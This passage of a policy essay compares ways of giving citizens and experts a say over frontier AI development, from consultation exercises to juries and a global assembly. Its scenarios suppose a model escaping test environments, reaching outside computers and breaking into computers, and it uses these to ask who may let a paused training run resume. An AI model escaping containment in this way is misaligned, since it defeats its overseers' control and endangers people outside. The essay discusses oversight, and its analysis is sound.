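Ovadya and colleagues put Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums at L1. They say Collective Constitutional AI could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set its rules for editing and rejecting principles in advance. By the same definitions, the Stanford forum and the Global Dialogues are also L1. So was the Taiwanese assembly, because the legislature still had to pass the law. Red-teaming hardly fits on the scale, because the participants don't decide anything together.

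They give only one high grade, an L4, to the binding rulings that Meta's Oversight Board makes on individual posts. They place the board's wider policy advice at L1. But the board wasn't designed to represent the public, and its members are mostly lawyers, academics and journalists, so it is closer to expert rule. Still, it shows that a company can choose to give up the final say on a narrow subject.

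A good L1 process should satisfy people who have only a claim to be asked, but people who have a claim to decide need at least L3. Even at L3, the authority still chooses what the public decides and when. A company could let the public make binding decisions about its chatbot's sense of humour and still decide alone whether to continue a dangerous training run. L4 partly solves this problem, because the company can't avoid the question once the condition occurs.

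Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level isn't always better, because binding an organisation to a badly informed or unrepresentative decision can be dangerous. They think the moral case for handing over power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who can't reasonably opt out and the effects are large enough to make it worthwhile. One of their examples is setting the safety threshold a model must meet before release. Several of them work for organisations that run or promote processes for giving the public a say, so they have an interest in the idea, and two worked at Meta. But their conditions are reasonable, and a frontier training run seems to meet all of them.

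### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (June 2023) argued for choosing ordinary people by lot in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*. Amodei later called for slower development in an essay, and he and Altman promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to their companies. Eleven days after Amodei's essay, Landemore and Tang (September 2026) made a more specific proposal in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

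They describe two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China, and argue that each resembles a "stag hunt". In this story from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so they leave only if they stop trusting each other.

In an invented example, a company gains 10 if it and its rival both slow down, nothing if it slows down while its rival races, and 6 if it races, whatever its rival does. It should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. At 50%, slowing down is worth only 5 on average, so the company races. If inspections raise the chance to 90%, slowing down is worth 9. Each company only needs assurance about the other, so no world government has to force them to slow down.

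Anthropic has described its position in roughly these terms. In a statement quoted in *Akash's Shortform*, the company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. But if racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 12, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and assurance no longer helps. Some governments may see it this way. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and that Amodei wouldn't slow American companies by more than their lead over China.

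Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. They think outside evaluators can begin to provide the verification. But they object that the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds used in the evaluations, which gives a rival company little reason to feel reassured and a rival government even less.

If a model succeeds in 4% of its attempts to escape a test environment and the company's limit is 5%, an evaluator can honestly report that it passed. As with GPT-6 Astra's test results, better measurement wouldn't show that the limit was right. According to the Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark.

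However, a rival's distrust is a reason for someone independent to set the threshold, and scientists could do that as well as citizens could. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) describes the United Nations' existing Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 researchers from different regions. Beijing might well trust that panel more than a group of people drawn by lot. To prefer citizens, one also has to accept that a threshold depends on risk tolerance and on who bears the danger, and that expertise doesn't settle these. The case for citizens therefore needs both the stag hunt argument, which explains why the companies shouldn't set the limit, and the shoe argument, which explains why the public should help set it.

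Landemore's August essay describes a possible route to such an assembly. AI systems would first question hundreds of millions of people and draft a statement of what they want from the technology and what it should never do. Smaller groups of people would then discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators. Local and national assemblies would follow, and finally the United Nations would convene a global assembly, which could ratify or replace the earlier drafts. Landemore compares the result's legal force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring. That would still be L1 on the Democracy Levels, at least at first.

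### A veto for scientists and a veto for the public

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". This would give both scientists and the public more power over whether it is developed. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

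Because both conditions must hold, each group has a veto and neither can order development to go ahead. The ban would stay if nearly all scientists thought a project safe but most people didn't want it, or if the public were enthusiastic but scientists were divided. This fits the shoe argument well, because scientists couldn't impose their own risk tolerance, and a public that had misjudged the danger couldn't approve a project by itself.

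The division between the two isn't clean, because scientists would still be making a value judgment when they called development "safe". The statement also doesn't define "broad" or "strong", and small changes in wording can move a poll by 20 points. Having two vetoes also favours waiting. A great-grandmother who hopes that superintelligence will cure her has no corresponding power to end the ban, even if delay is the greater danger for her. Supporters could answer that a mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken launch. That is true for humanity as a whole, but she could die before the mistake is corrected.

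### Objections to consulting the public

Some people object to giving the public a say because they want the market or experts to decide. Townhall argues that voters would let fear stop progress and that customers already steer AI by choosing what to use. Customers do influence products this way, but their choice of chatbot doesn't protect them from other people's AI agents.

Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026) makes a better case for experts. Its author, a longtime Intel employee, helped companies and police cut the time it took to pass on information about sexually exploited children from about 30 days to 24 hours, and wants engineers, lawyers and other specialists to lead on AI safety too. But in that case everyone already agreed on the aim, as in Landemore's example of the muggings on a bridge. The American public may have some sympathy with letting experts lead. Rose (2026),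 in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than government or industry to set guardrails. That result doesn't show whether they want experts to have the last word.

Critics on the other side say that consultation gives people no power. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* calls Collective Constitutional AI dressed-up market research, because the company decides what to do with the answers and never asks whether it should build the technology. This criticism is largely right about the exercises so far. A company could answer that even L1 advice sometimes changes a model, as the disability principle did. It could also move to L2 by publishing rules for when it may reject advice. But a company's promise doesn't bind its next chief executive, so a binding process on a serious risk would probably need a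 law.

The more power a process has, the more it matters who controls it. Collective Constitutional AI screened out people who knew little about AI, although AI affects them too. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans select three constitutions for AI models. Models would have to follow one of them to qualify for federal contracts. Before starting, the council members would spend three months learning about AI from material compiled by experts in government and industry. Those experts could influence the council's choice through the material, without telling members how to vote.

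*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of such assemblies, makes the usual argument that choosing members by lottery makes them hard to capture. A lottery does keep lobbyists from choosing the members, but it doesn't prevent bias in the briefing they receive. Courts deal with this problem by letting opposing sides call witnesses, and an assembly could similarly have critics of the company and people who live with its systems write part of the material. Using AI to summarise the discussion raises another problem. Landemore cites a comparison of 25 leading models by The Economist, which found that their values were often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. She suggests having several models check each other, though she admits that a few companies would control them all.

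Expert bodies can be captured too. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes a paper co-written by Bogen, a former Meta employee, that warns that outside evaluators could be captured. The paper also notes that the industry's proposals for these evaluators focus mostly on catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights.

Both companies and supporters of citizens' assemblies worry about how slow democratic processes can be. Amodei said in February 2026 that representative governments might contribute to Claude's constitution, but not yet, because legislatures are so slow. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, supports assemblies but thinks they are badly suited to finding the technical cause of an AI incident, because the work takes specialised knowledge and sharing the details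 could be dangerous. Xiyue adds that an emergency demands a quick response, but that public authority should still stay within limits set democratically. The sensible answer is for citizens to set those limits before the emergency. Ovadya and colleagues argue more generally that good democratic processes needn't be slow, but nobody has yet shown this for a decision as technical and contested as one about a training run.

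People outside rich countries have been largely absent from these exercises. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, complain that the 2025 Paris AI summit included few public voices of any kind. They support a permanent global assembly, whose organisers planned to start with climate change. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to make community assemblies and a global assembly part of international AI governance. A global lottery would change who takes part, giving Americans about 6 of 150 seats. But the United States has roughly three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times, so the assembly would depend on that country to carry out its decisions.

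The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich made the most systematic case against public participation in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He argued that most decisions about AI don't raise a problem of legitimacy that more participation would solve. He also thought that participation duplicates existing institutions and takes so much time and money that it creates new injustices. It can overlook serious moral problems, he argued, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it. He would rather make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

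Many of these objections are convincing for ordinary products. A spelling checker doesn't need an assembly's approval, and a hospital cleaner with two jobs has less time to attend an assembly than a retired lawyer. Paying participants and choosing them by lot reduces that unfairness but doesn't remove it. The objection about legitimacy is weaker for a training run that could harm people everywhere, since nobody can opt out.

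Himmelreich's point about duplication is harder to answer, because citizens can already elect legislators who regulate AI. But existing institutions can fail to turn what people want into policy. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash in the November 2026 elections, and calls policy massively out of line with what voters say they want. A standalone bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, or 67 there and 290 in the House to override a veto. Voters in an election also have to weigh taxes, immigration and AI all at once, so the result can't show a regulator where to set a threshold. An assembly can address that narrower question, but voters can't remove its members at the next election. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should pay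 more attention to lasting publics than to temporary groups such as assemblies. A trade union or a patients' association can check a year later whether a company kept its word, whereas an assembly disbands when its work is done.

### Resuming a paused training run

The designs differ most clearly when applied to the same decision. Suppose a company has paused a training run because its model broke out of a test environment and reached outside computers. Engineers have added safeguards, and the executives want to resume. Some designs in the table are adapted because they were meant for other decisions.

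| Design | Experts' part | Citizens' part | Who can let the run resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Test the safeguards against the company's threshold | None | The company |
| Consultation at L1 | Estimate the risk and summarise the answers | Say what risk they would accept and what worries them | The company |
| Public red-teaming | Set the challenges and repair the faults | Try to break the new safeguards | The company |
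| Frazier's council | Draft sets of rules and test how they work | Choose three sets in advance | The company, which loses federal contracts if it follows none of them |
| Jury at L4 | Estimate the risk and answer questions | Set the acceptance threshold and decide whether the run meets it | The jury, which meets automatically after a pause |
| Landemore and Tang's assembly | Verify what each company is doing | Judge the acceptable pace for everyone | Companies and governments, unless they agree to be bound |
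| Statement on Superintelligence | Reach a consensus that the project is safe and controllable | Give strong support | Nobody, until both conditions hold |

The last row applies only if the run aims at superintelligence. In the first three rows, citizens may supply useful facts but cannot stop the run.

The jury at L4 gives citizens the most direct power, but its task is harder than the table makes it look. Suppose the jury says that the chance of a serious escape during the rest of the run must be below 1 in 1,000. The evaluators' best estimate is 1 in 2,000, but they are only 80% sure that the true figure is below the limit. The jury therefore also has to say how sure they must be. The run can resume if it requires 75%, but the engineers have to do more tests if it requires 95%. Because of inductive risk, letting the evaluators set the required confidence would return part of the value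 judgment to them. The evaluators should still decide which tests are informative. This is close to Christiano's division of labour, with the jury available to answer questions that nobody foresaw.

The jury should also invite evidence from people such as a pharmacist who knows how long her town's insulin would last if deliveries stopped, because selecting jurors by lottery would probably leave them out.

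The argument that public decisions are too slow applies much more to stopping the run in an emergency than to resuming it. If a model is breaking into computers, an engineer should be able to halt it without asking anyone. Once it has stopped, a jury can take six weeks to decide whether to resume it without adding any danger from that run. The delay may still postpone a medicine or let a rival move ahead, and the jury should hear from the people who would be harmed by it.
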